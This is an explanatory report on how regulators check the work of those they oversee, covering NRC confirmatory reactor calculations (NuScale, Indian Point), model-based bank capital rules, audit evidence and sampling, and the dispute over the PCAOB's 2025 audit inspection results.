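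In the NuScale review, the NRC staff's own evaluation helped change what reviewers examined. The cooling water in NuScale's reactor contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and limits the chain reaction. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into water with very little boron. If enough of this water collected beside the core and then flowed into it quickly, the chain reaction could restart. NuScale changed its emergency cooling design in 2020 after the NRC's outside advisers commented on it.

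NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, written by a staff member, concluded that the changes could reduce dilution before the emergency cooling system operated but made no significant difference to how the boron moved afterwards. The advisers had meanwhile asked what would happen if operators then turned on pumps that were not part of the plant's safety equipment. The concern was now that operators trying to help might push the diluted water into the core. The staff member worked through possible sequences with colleagues from other NRC offices. NuScale had also calculated that the water might slosh back and forth and mix the boron back in. According to NRC staff, neither they nor the company relied on this effect in their evaluations.

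In both cases, the NRC's work changed what the staff assumed or asked. Neither case involved an NRC calculation that changed a plant's result from pass to fail, which would be more direct evidence of the value of confirmatory analysis.

The NRC expects running its own calculations to matter more for accident-tolerant fuels, which use new materials such as chromium-coated cladding. Codes for these fuels will probably rest on fewer experiments, so their results will be less certain and may leave the plant less margin. The NRC calls its ability to run its own calculations "critical" for confidence in these reviews. But its codes are limited by the same shortage of experiments. A second calculation can show that the answer depends heavily on some property of the new cladding, but someone still has to measure that property.

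### How independent is the second calculation?

The NRC built TRACE by combining three older codes, TRAC-P, TRAC-B and RELAP, and industry codes are based on the same families of codes. NuScale developed its loss-of-coolant code from a version of RELAP5. The owners of boiling-water reactors had used TRACG, General Electric's version of TRAC, for the accident that Yarsky studied. Two related codes may contain the same formula for how steam cools a hot rod. If that formula is wrong, both answers will be wrong in the same direction and close to each other.

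The NRC and the companies also use many of the same experiments, because there are only so many large test facilities. The NRC is working with fuel vendors and others to get data on the new materials in accident-tolerant fuels. The licensee also supplies the description of the plant, so confirmatory analysis can miss false inputs just as an FDA reanalysis can. If the licensee overstates how much water a pump delivers and NRC staff copy the figure into TRACE, the two calculations will agree, but the real plant would handle the accident worse than they predict.

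Running its own calculations also takes scarce expertise. Each of the four experts on TRACE spent five working weeks on part of the documentation, and Wallis estimated that one person would need about twenty weeks to cover all of it. Someone also has to build a model of each plant and understand the results.

At Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, the regulator's own calculation was the problem. In 2014 a pipeline company planned to run a 42-inch natural gas pipeline across the site. The plant's licensee, Entergy, concluded that a rupture would not significantly reduce safety, and an NRC physical scientist ran what the agency called independent confirmatory calculations. A member of the public challenged the work, and the agency's inspector general investigated. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines at the Indian Point* describes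 four calculations for the point where the pipeline came closest to the plant:

- With the maximum rate of gas release, none of the equipment was far enough away to meet the safety criterion.
- The scientist then took 65% credit for the pipeline's extra protection, such as thicker pipe and concrete mats. The equipment still failed.
- With an average release rate and no credit, equipment inside the main security fence passed but some equipment outside it failed.
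- With both the average rate and the 65% credit, everything passed, and he made no further adjustments.

When asked for the basis of these choices, he replied, "That is my call. That is my assumption." His former branch chief said that he seemed to have worked backwards from a desired result. A senior manager objected that the extra protection was meant to make a rupture less likely and would not make an explosion smaller. The FDA makes sponsors fix their main analysis in advance to prevent them from working backwards in this way, but the NRC had no such rule for its own staff.

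The software was also wrong for the job. The scientist used ALOHA, a program that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration designed for emergency teams at chemical spills. Its developers told investigators that ALOHA was not meant for explosions of gas in the state found inside this pipe. It also could not model a three-minute release, although the NRC said it had used ALOHA to do so. The three-minute figure came from Entergy, as the time the pipeline's operators would need to close the valves. The NRC never checked that figure, and the pipeline company told investigators that closing the valves would take at least six minutes.

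The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission relied on the NRC's work when it approved the pipeline in March 2015. Its order wrongly stated that the NRC had given no credit for the extra protection. The NRC requires licensees to have quality assurance programmes for their safety calculations, but the NRC itself had no such programme for this type of calculation and no formal peer review. The NRC told the challenger that a qualified engineer had reviewed the analysis. That engineer told investigators that others at the agency were better qualified, and he had looked mainly at Entergy's analysis.

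An NRC team reviewed the matter again in 2020 and concluded that the reactors were still safe, so the original conclusion may have been right. But the calculation was poor evidence for it. The calculation may also have done harm, because another agency trusted the result more than it would have trusted Entergy's claim alone.

### Approving the method instead of the model

In July 2026, the NRC proposed to review fewer changes to licensees' models. Under the proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a licensee could set up a programme for testing its models and estimating their uncertainty. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method, the licensee could make some changes to that method without asking first. The agency argues that this would especially help designers of new types of reactor, who could improve their models as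 operating data came in.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the rule in general but doubts that argument. Established companies can validate a model against test data and decades of operation, but developers of new reactors have little of either, so they may find it hard to use such a programme. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the same package would revise the emergency cooling criteria for more highly enriched fuel and let applicants propose alternatives to fixed limits, including those on temperature. Comments closed on August 31. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule.

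Bank supervisors have used a similar arrangement for years. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, a large bank could use its own models, once its supervisor had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Lower estimates reduced the capital the bank needed.

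*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied the introduction of Basel II in Germany in 2007. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the study could compare loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's model with loans still under the older, fixed requirements. In the first group, default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. The underestimates were larger at banks with more to gain from them.

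The financial crisis began soon after the change, and even models built in good faith might not have predicted it, but it affected both groups of loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans in the first group, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor. Approving the models had not prevented the underestimates. A reactor licensee has a similar reason to prefer a model that leaves it more margin, though a reactor's physics is easier to test by experiment than whether a borrower will repay.

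The US Federal Reserve runs its own models each year to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results help set the banks' capital requirements. The banks supply the detailed data for these models, so the Fed, like the NRC, has an independent model but relies on industry for its inputs.

For years the Fed published only partial descriptions of these models. It argued that banks with the full details could choose investments whose risks the models understated, and that banks might all copy the Fed's models and miss the same risks. Banks complained that they could not understand or challenge the calculations behind their requirements. Several trade groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed should have let the public comment on the models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish both for comment. Michael Barr, a Fed governor,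 opposed the plan because he expected it to make the tests easier to game and less demanding.

The NRC has less reason than the Fed to keep its models secret, because a bank that finds a weak spot in the Fed's model can swap assets within days, while a licensee can't rebuild its reactor to suit a quirk in TRACE. The NRC shares its codes with regulators abroad, who test them and report errors, and Geelhood and colleagues count more than 55 organisations that use FRAPCON. A licensee could still adjust its own model until it agreed with the NRC's code, and the NRC would then learn much less from comparing them.

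## How do auditors examine accounts that management has prepared?

Much of an audit consists of finding records that someone other than the company controls and comparing them with the accounts. If a company reports that a customer owes it $3 million, the auditor can write to the customer, which has its own record of the debt. The NRC lacks this kind of evidence when it checks a reactor calculation. Comparing accounts with outside records works well for cash, stock and debts, but badly for figures that are really forecasts.

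An audit ends with the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor must first obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This is a high level of assurance, short of a guarantee, and the standard doesn't give a percentage for it. At most large public companies the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures that keep the records accurate, such as having a second person approve each payment.

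### Deciding where to look

Auditors start where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The PCAOB distinguishes inherent risk (how prone a figure is to misstatement before anyone checks it), control risk (the chance that the company's controls miss the misstatement) and detection risk (the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too). A traditional formula multiplies the three to get the overall audit risk. Suppose an auditor will accept an overall risk of 5%, assumes an inherent risk of 100%, and thinks the controls would miss half of all misstatements. Detection risk can then be as high as 10%, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the controls turn out to be worthless, detection risk has to fall to 5%, which takes more testing.

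These percentages are judgements, and a wrong judgement about controls can leave an auditor with too little evidence. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives an example from the audit of a consumer-goods company. Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue. It still relied on controls when deciding how many of one unit's sales to test, and the inspectors found the sample too small.

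Auditors also decide how large an error must be to matter. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. To plan their work, auditors turn this into a dollar amount, often starting from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $10 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million. They set a lower limit, called tolerable misstatement, for each account because several smaller errors can add up to a material one.

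Small amounts can still be material. The PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* gives the example of a minor illegal payment that could lead to a large liability, and notes that a small misstatement may also be material if it is deliberate. American investors rarely learn what dollar threshold the auditor used for materiality. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* studied these thresholds using documents that the eight largest firms had submitted to the PCAOB for inspections.

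### Testing a sample

An auditor tests a control by checking whether it operated on a sample of the occasions when it should have. Suppose 5% of a company's payments lack the required approval. As with the 59 runs of a reactor code, the chance that 59 random payments were all approved is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and it is lower still if more than 5% lack approval. An auditor who checks 59 random payments and finds that all were approved can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the payments lack approval.

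The number of payments an auditor needs to sample depends heavily on the error rate the auditor wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the total number of payments, as long as that total is large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong, the auditor has to check 299 and find no errors. A 5% limit still allows for up to 50,000 faulty approvals in a million payments, although a payment without an approval may still be proper.

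Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked sampling experts at six large firms about their practices. When planning tests of controls, the firms usually expected to find no errors. Their stated policies implied samples of 22 to 59 items, and 22 items without an error give only 90% confidence that fewer than 10% are wrong. Two firms said that a team that finds an error may double the sample and accept the control if no more turn up. If a control fails 5% of the time and the first sample has 59 items, this option raises the risk of accepting the control from 4.8% to about 5.6%. Most of the firms also allowed haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without a deliberate pattern. The arithmetic assumes random selection, which people are not good at imitating.

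When auditors test an account balance, they estimate how many dollars are wrong. They generally examine every item larger than the tolerable misstatement and sample the rest. The usual method, monetary unit sampling, gives each dollar an equal chance of selection, so a $100,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be chosen as a $1,000 one. The auditor then projects any errors onto the whole account. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000, which projects to $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, the account has failed. One expert told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes skip the projection because the errors in the sample look trivial.

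### Evidence from outside the company

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company generally ranks above evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence that comes through someone else, and original documents rank above copies. The company's own information is more reliable if its controls over that information work. Asking the company's staff never provides enough evidence by itself.

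This ranking exists because a manager who has invented a sale can usually invent the invoice too. A real customer keeps its own books and has no reason to confirm a debt it doesn't owe. To deceive an auditor who writes to the customer, the manager has to recruit the customer, impersonate it or intercept the letter. The McKesson & Robbins audit showed that gathering more evidence of the same poor kind doesn't help.

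When a company emails its auditor a document from an outside source, such as a bank statement, someone at the company may have edited the file first. A new paragraph of AS 1105 requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled such records, and to test either the records for changes or the company's controls over them. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so auditors are now applying it to most companies' 2026 accounts for the first time.

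The PCAOB's *AS 2310* tells auditors to check cash held by others and customers' debts with the outside source. They can send a confirmation request or look at the source's information directly, for instance on the bank's secure website. An auditor who uses confirmations has to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies without going through the company. A reply from an unexpected address may mean that someone has intercepted the request. A blank form, on which the customer fills in the balance, can give better evidence than one that states the balance and asks the customer to agree, but fewer customers return it. Auditors can't rely solely on letters that ask for a reply only if something is wrong, because silence may mean that nobody read them.

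If experience suggests that customers won't reply, the auditor can instead use evidence such as later payments, shipping documents and signed contracts. Some of this evidence may come through the company, which would make it weaker.

### When someone hides the errors

The 95% figure holds only if the wrong items are on the list the auditor samples from and the auditor recognises them when checking them. Someone committing fraud can make either condition fail.

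If a company leaves $20 million of unpaid bills out of its records, an auditor could check every recorded bill and find no errors. To find the missing bills, the auditor has to start from another list, such as the payments the company made after year-end, and work back to what it owed. Shipping documents can similarly reveal unrecorded sales.

Forgery breaks the other assumption. Let *p* be the share of items that are false and *d* the chance that the auditor recognises a false item. The chance that 59 random items all appear correct is (1 − *pd*)⁵⁹. If a fifth of a company's sales are invented and the auditor can always tell, that chance is about 1 in 500,000. If the auditor recognises only one forgery in twenty, it is 55%. If the forgeries are perfect, it is 100%, whatever the sample size. In practice *d* may be close to 0 or 1, because the same person often makes all the forgeries, and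 an auditor who accepts one will probably accept the next.

According to the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to do so. Evidence from outside the company can also be false if a customer or supplier is part of the fraud. Forged bank documents helped hide missing cash at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

Fraud can also be too rare for a sample to catch. Senior managers can override controls that otherwise work well, and may need only one false entry at the end of the year to commit fraud. If the company made a million entries, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.006% chance of including that one. Auditors therefore have to look for suspicious journal entries. The PCAOB also suggests steps that make concealment harder, such as counting cash without warning, or counting the stock at every site on the same day so the company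 can't move goods between sites. Auditors may need to open boxes, or check whether a stack of goods is hollow in the middle.

### Estimates

A customer can confirm that it owes a company $3 million but may never pay. The accounts have to include an estimate of how much the company will fail to collect, and no outside record can confirm that estimate in advance.

US rules require banks to estimate the losses they expect over the whole life of their loans, and this estimate can determine whether a bank's year looks good or bad. For example, a hypothetical bank has $10 billion of loans and $200 million of pre-tax profit. If it expects 2% of the loans to default and to lose 40% of the money on those loans, its expected loss is $80 million. If it expects 3% to default, the expected loss is $120 million. Changing the expected default rate by only a quarter of a percentage point changes the expected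 loss by $10 million, which equals the materiality level in the earlier example.

Goodwill is even harder to audit. When one company buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill, which it must write down if the acquired business turns out to be worth less. Managers estimate what the business is worth from their own forecasts, and they are often the ones who decided to buy it. Suppose a business is recorded in the accounts at $800 million, including goodwill. Managers expect it to produce $50 million in cash next year, growing by 3% a year forever, and discount future cash at 9% a year. The business is then worth 50 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03), or $833 million, and no write-down is needed. If they forecast growth of 2% instead, it is worth $714 million, and the company has to report a loss of $86 million.

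The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine:

- They can test the company's process, by checking its data and method and asking whether its main assumptions are reasonable. A bank shouldn't assume low unemployment for its loan losses and high unemployment elsewhere in the accounts.
- They can make their own estimate and compare it with the company's, much as the NRC does with reactor calculations. If they borrow the company's data or assumptions, they have to test those first.
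- They can look at what happened after the end of the year. A borrower's bankruptcy in January may show that its loan was already bad in December. But the largest companies must file their accounts within about two months, and most loans last for years.

An auditor's own estimate is often a range. If the auditor concludes that any loss between $70 million and $110 million is reasonable, the bank can report $70 million and the auditor can't call it a misstatement, even though the range is four times the materiality level. Managers could choose the most favorable figure for every estimate in the accounts, so auditors have to consider whether the estimates, taken together, lean the same way. They can also compare earlier estimates with actual results, which may reveal habitual optimism, but only after investors have relied on the figures.

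The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) warns that auditors may anchor on management's number and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. At firms that audit smaller companies, inspectors often found that auditors had tested the main assumptions only by questioning managers or repeating the arithmetic. Auditors' independent estimates can also be poor. In another of the Deloitte audits, the firm independently estimated the debts that customers would not pay, but inspectors found that it had no reasonable basis for its assumptions.

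### Signing the opinion

Before signing the audit report, the auditor asks managers for a letter confirming what they have told the auditor, including that they have handed over all the financial records. Dishonest managers will sign it, so the letter can only supplement other evidence. A refusal to sign is more informative, and under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* it rules out an unqualified (clean) opinion and is ordinarily reason enough for the auditor to give no opinion or resign.

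The auditor then adds up the errors that the company has not corrected, including projected ones, and considers whether they are material. If they are, managers usually change the accounts. If managers refuse, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for a stated problem, or an adverse opinion, which means they are not fair. An auditor can't stop a company from trading, but the SEC generally does not accept accounts with either opinion. A company that needs to file therefore has a strong reason to settle the disagreement or look for an auditor more likely to accept its accounts.

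### Who hires and pays the auditor

The company pays for the audit, but the auditor answers to the board's audit committee rather than to management. The PCAOB requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails this requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that the auditor could judge impartially.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also limits what else an audit firm can sell to a company it audits. The firm can't keep the company's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or act as its management, among other things. A firm that did these jobs would be checking its own work or taking the company's side, and it could lose more than the audit fee if it upset the client. The firm can still sell other services, including much tax work, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.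 The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

Other rules cover personal and financial ties. Auditors can't own shares in a company they audit, and large unpaid fees can compromise independence because they give the audit firm a stake in the client's finances. The PCAOB reviewed 62 of Deloitte's audits and found ten cases in which the audit committee had not approved a service in advance, and two audits with problematic unpaid fees. Deloitte reported 110 possible breaches over twelve months, involving about 3% of the public companies it audited. In 34 of these possible breaches, the firm or its people had investments in audit clients, and 21 of those involved a member of the audit team. Deloitte or the lead auditor concluded in every case that the auditor's objectivity had not suffered.

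## What do inspections of audit firms find, and how far can the rates be trusted?

The PCAOB's findings on Deloitte came from its inspection programme, in which government-backed inspectors check some of each firm's finished audits. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. It has more than 500 inspectors, according to a board member's statement on the 2026 budget.

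The best-known result is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. At the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), this share fell from 26% in 2023 to 8% in 2025. People disagree about whether the audits improved that much or the inspections became more lenient.

### How an inspection works

Inspectors choose most audits for review because they think the accounts are especially likely to contain a material misstatement. They consider the company's industry and size, the problems its auditor probably faced, and whether it has large operations in emerging markets, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). The audit firm has no say in the choice, but KPMG once used leaked inspection plans to prepare. In 2025, the PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four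 firm. It chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" reviewed the other four to study particular topics, such as work sent to offshore service centres.

Inspectors review selected parts of each audit. They read the work papers, which are the auditor's record of its tests and conclusions, and interview the people who did the work. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still see a problem, they send the firm a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing (PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*).

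PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) includes a typical example. A technology company had recorded no tax on some of its foreign subsidiaries' profits because it said it planned to keep the money invested abroad. EY asked managers about these plans but did nothing else to check the company's evidence for them. The audit was deficient even if the company really had such plans.

The PCAOB then drafts a report on the firm. It publishes the Part I.A deficiencies, other breaches of its standards, and apparent breaches of the independence rules. It identifies each company only by a letter and, usually, an industry, so shareholders can't tell whether their own company's audit was deficient.

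Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, the system meant to ensure that its audits meet the standards. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB must keep these criticisms secret if the firm addresses them to its satisfaction within 12 months (OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*). Firms therefore have a strong reason to fix the problems, but the public never learns about the ones they fix. In September 2026, the PCAOB released withheld parts of two earlier reports because the firms had not done enough to address the criticisms.

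### How a firm can contest a finding

King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a law firm's advice to auditors, describes two opportunities to object. An audit firm has 30 days to dispute the draft report with the PCAOB's board, which can change any finding for any reason. After the board issues the final report, the audit firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC decides within 30 days whether to take the case and normally rules within another 75. It can overturn a finding that is "arbitrary and capricious" or inconsistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a test that SEC officials have called a "high hurdle".

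While the SEC reviews a disputed finding, the PCAOB normally publishes the inspection report with the disputed passages blacked out. It later reissued one report with a note suggesting that the redaction was permanent, and the law firm King & Spalding inferred from this that the audit firm had won. King & Spalding advised other audit firms to ask the SEC to remove all traces of a redaction, so that clients would not know there had been another finding. Readers would then be unable to tell that the SEC had overturned a finding.

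### The deficiency rates

The rates up to 2024 come from *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025), and the Big Four figure for 2025 comes from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
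| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | No figure with the August 2026 reports | 8% |

The PCAOB published the 2025 reports on the six largest firms on August 13, 2026. Its announcement gave no rate for all firms. Across the six reports, 39 of 312 audits (12.5%) were deficient, compared with 81 of 312 (26%) a year earlier.

The two firms outside the Big Four did much worse. BDO had deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits (34%), down from 60% in 2024 and 86% in 2023. Grant Thornton had them in 9 of 27 (33%), down from 48%. The PCAOB also inspects audits of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. It found faults in 66% of the audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The 2025 inspections covered 103 audits by 61 firms (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Publishes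 Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits*, 2026).

The rate for all firms is high partly because many small firms do badly. In 2024, the rate was 61% among firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years and that don't belong to a global network. But the Big Four's clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, so the all-firm rate is a poor guide to the audits behind most of the money invested there. The all-firm rate also depends on which small firms are due for inspection. The 2024 figures left out BF Borgers, which the SEC had effectively shut down for fraudulent audits.

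### Why these are not error rates

Inspectors select risky audits, so their results probably overstate how often a typical audit is deficient. But they read only part of each audit and can miss deficiencies in the rest. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out.

The Big Four reports show how many of the deficient audits inspectors had chosen by risk, which gives some idea of how selection affects the rates. The totals for the four firms combine the reports on EY and Deloitte with PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026).

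| Inspection year | Deficient, chosen by risk | Deficient, chosen at random or by the target team |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The last column is closer to a typical audit, but the numbers are small and the target team did not choose audits at random. Even if all 64 audits in 2025 had been chosen at random, finding one deficiency would still be compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

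A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors generally can't tell, because they see what the auditor kept and what the company published, but not the company's own books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement (a correction to accounts already issued) among the 312 audits reviewed in 2025. The PCAOB mentions a restatement by a PwC client that year but says it was unrelated to its review. If this is the same case, the 2025 inspections led to no restatements. In 2024, an inspection of EY's work led one company to restate its accounts.

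The small number of restatements is only mildly reassuring. If the auditor didn't gather enough evidence and the inspector can't see the company's books, an error may go unnoticed. Most companies' accounts are probably about right before the audit, so a careless audit usually does no visible harm. Carelessness matters at the few companies whose accounts are badly wrong.

### New leadership and a smaller budget

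Erica Williams, who had chaired the PCAOB since January 2022 and pressed firms to reduce their deficiency rates, left in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair, along with three new board members (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). George Botic, who had been acting chair, stayed on the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives also passed a bill with a provision to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

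The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, reports that the PCAOB planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 over the year. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' by 42%. Botic pointed out that the PCAOB was already spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget, so spending fell by less than the budget did. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board has since approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement.

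These cuts can't explain much of the fall in deficiencies in 2025, because most of the cuts came later. The PCAOB reviewed as many audits at the six largest firms in 2025 as in 2024.

### The dispute over the 2025 results

EY improved the most, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 to 3 out of 64 in 2025. The PCAOB used the same mix of risk-based, random and target-team selections in both years. It reviewed EY's work on revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found that work deficient in 9. In 2025 it reviewed revenue work in 42 audits and found it deficient in 1.

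EY says the improvement was a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and staff. Richard Jackson, a senior EY technology executive, told CFO Dive that the firm had simplified its audit process, removed unnecessary steps and spent more on training. EY introduced generative AI only in 2026, so that can't have affected the results. The investment began in 2024 and the 2025 inspections mostly covered 2024 accounts, so it had little time to take effect. EY's deficiency rate was also already falling, from 46% in 2022 to 37% in 2023 and 28% in 2024. PCAOB staff attributed the 2024 improvement at larger firms to more time working together in person, better training of junior staff and closer supervision.

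George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical of the results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. These figures make it very unlikely that inspectors happened to pick better audits in 2025, but they don't show whether the firms improved, the inspectors became more lenient, or the PCAOB changed its view of which audits were risky.

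Kramer also argues that the improvement was too fast. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 17% in 2025, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. This argument is weaker, because 2022 was already a bad year. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, when Deloitte's was 4%, so the 2025 results are unusually good but close to what the PCAOB reported five years earlier. The PCAOB blamed the rise after 2020 on the pandemic, but tougher inspections could have contributed.

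The reports' dates are Kramer's other main evidence. The PCAOB had dated all four of the previous year's reports February 26, 2025. This time the dates were May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG, June 12 for PwC and July 22 for EY. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. He thinks it somewhat less likely that the SEC was responsible, because an SEC review would normally have left a redacted report, and none appeared. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work at EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and Kramer wants confirmation that all three stayed out of any decision about the firm. He admits that his explanation means "piling one speculation on top of another", but thinks it even more speculative to suppose that all four firms improved massively at the same time.

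The timing counts against part of his explanation. On October 1, 2025, four months before the new chair took office, EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10%, or at most six of its 64 audits (Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025)). If EY had counted every finding it knew of, the new board could have removed at most three, while the total fell by 15. EY may have left out findings it expected to overturn, but the acting chair had also reported better preliminary results for the largest firms before the new board arrived (Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025)).

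Most of the improvement was therefore probably already in the inspectors' findings before the new board could change them. The inspectors could still have become more lenient as the SEC's attitude changed. In December 2025, the SEC's chief accountant said a fresh look at the programme could help avoid "unnecessary inspection findings". The four firms' reports cited the standard on auditing internal controls 105 times in 2024 and 27 times in 2025. Inspectors have to judge whether an auditor tested a control well enough, so greater leniency might show up first in these citations, but so might the effects of the simpler procedures and better training that EY describes.

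A survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators found that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose again in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This is some evidence against firms' claims that worldwide investments in technology have improved their audits. It doesn't settle the matter, because a firm's national branches can differ greatly in quality, and so can the regulators that inspect them.

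The PCAOB could test Kramer's explanation by publishing how many comment forms its inspectors issued in 2025 and how many of the resulting findings the board or the SEC removed. It used comment forms to estimate some of the 2024 rates before finishing all the reports. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the same information, which the firms are allowed to share. To find out whether inspectors themselves had become more lenient, someone would have to re-review a sample of the 2025 audits by the standards inspectors applied in 2023.

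Future inspection results may be harder to compare with these. PCAOB staff have suggested basing inspections on each firm's quality control, reviewing fewer audits at lower-risk firms and relying in part on the firms' own testing. Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) reports that the staff would also sort findings on a new scale, from "Audit Failure / Not Independent" to "No / Limited Improvement Required". The board has not adopted these ideas, but its new five-year plan includes an overhaul of inspections.

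### Do inspections improve audits?

Deficiency rates can't show whether inspections improve audits, because the rates depend on how strict inspectors are, and that may change. Researchers have instead looked for effects of inspections on the opinions auditors give and on how investors react to companies' results.

Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The comparison is less conclusive because countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways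 that affected audits.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2017) compares changes at audit firms where inspectors had reported many deficient audits of internal controls with changes at firms where they had reported fewer. After more critical reports, auditors gave more adverse opinions on clients' controls, including those of clients whose accounts did in fact contain misstatements. The auditors also charged higher fees, which suggests they were doing more work.

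*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded to the oversight of auditors. Inspections began at different times for different auditors and companies, so the researchers could separate the effect of inspections from other changes in the market. Share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after oversight began. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, but this isn't direct evidence that the figures were more accurate.

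DeFond and Lennox's result makes it plausible that years of critical reports led the Big Four to improve. It also suggests that if inspectors have become more lenient, auditors have less reason to do the extra work, and their audits could get worse while the published deficiency rates stay low.

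## What are inspectors allowed to see, and how much do they check?

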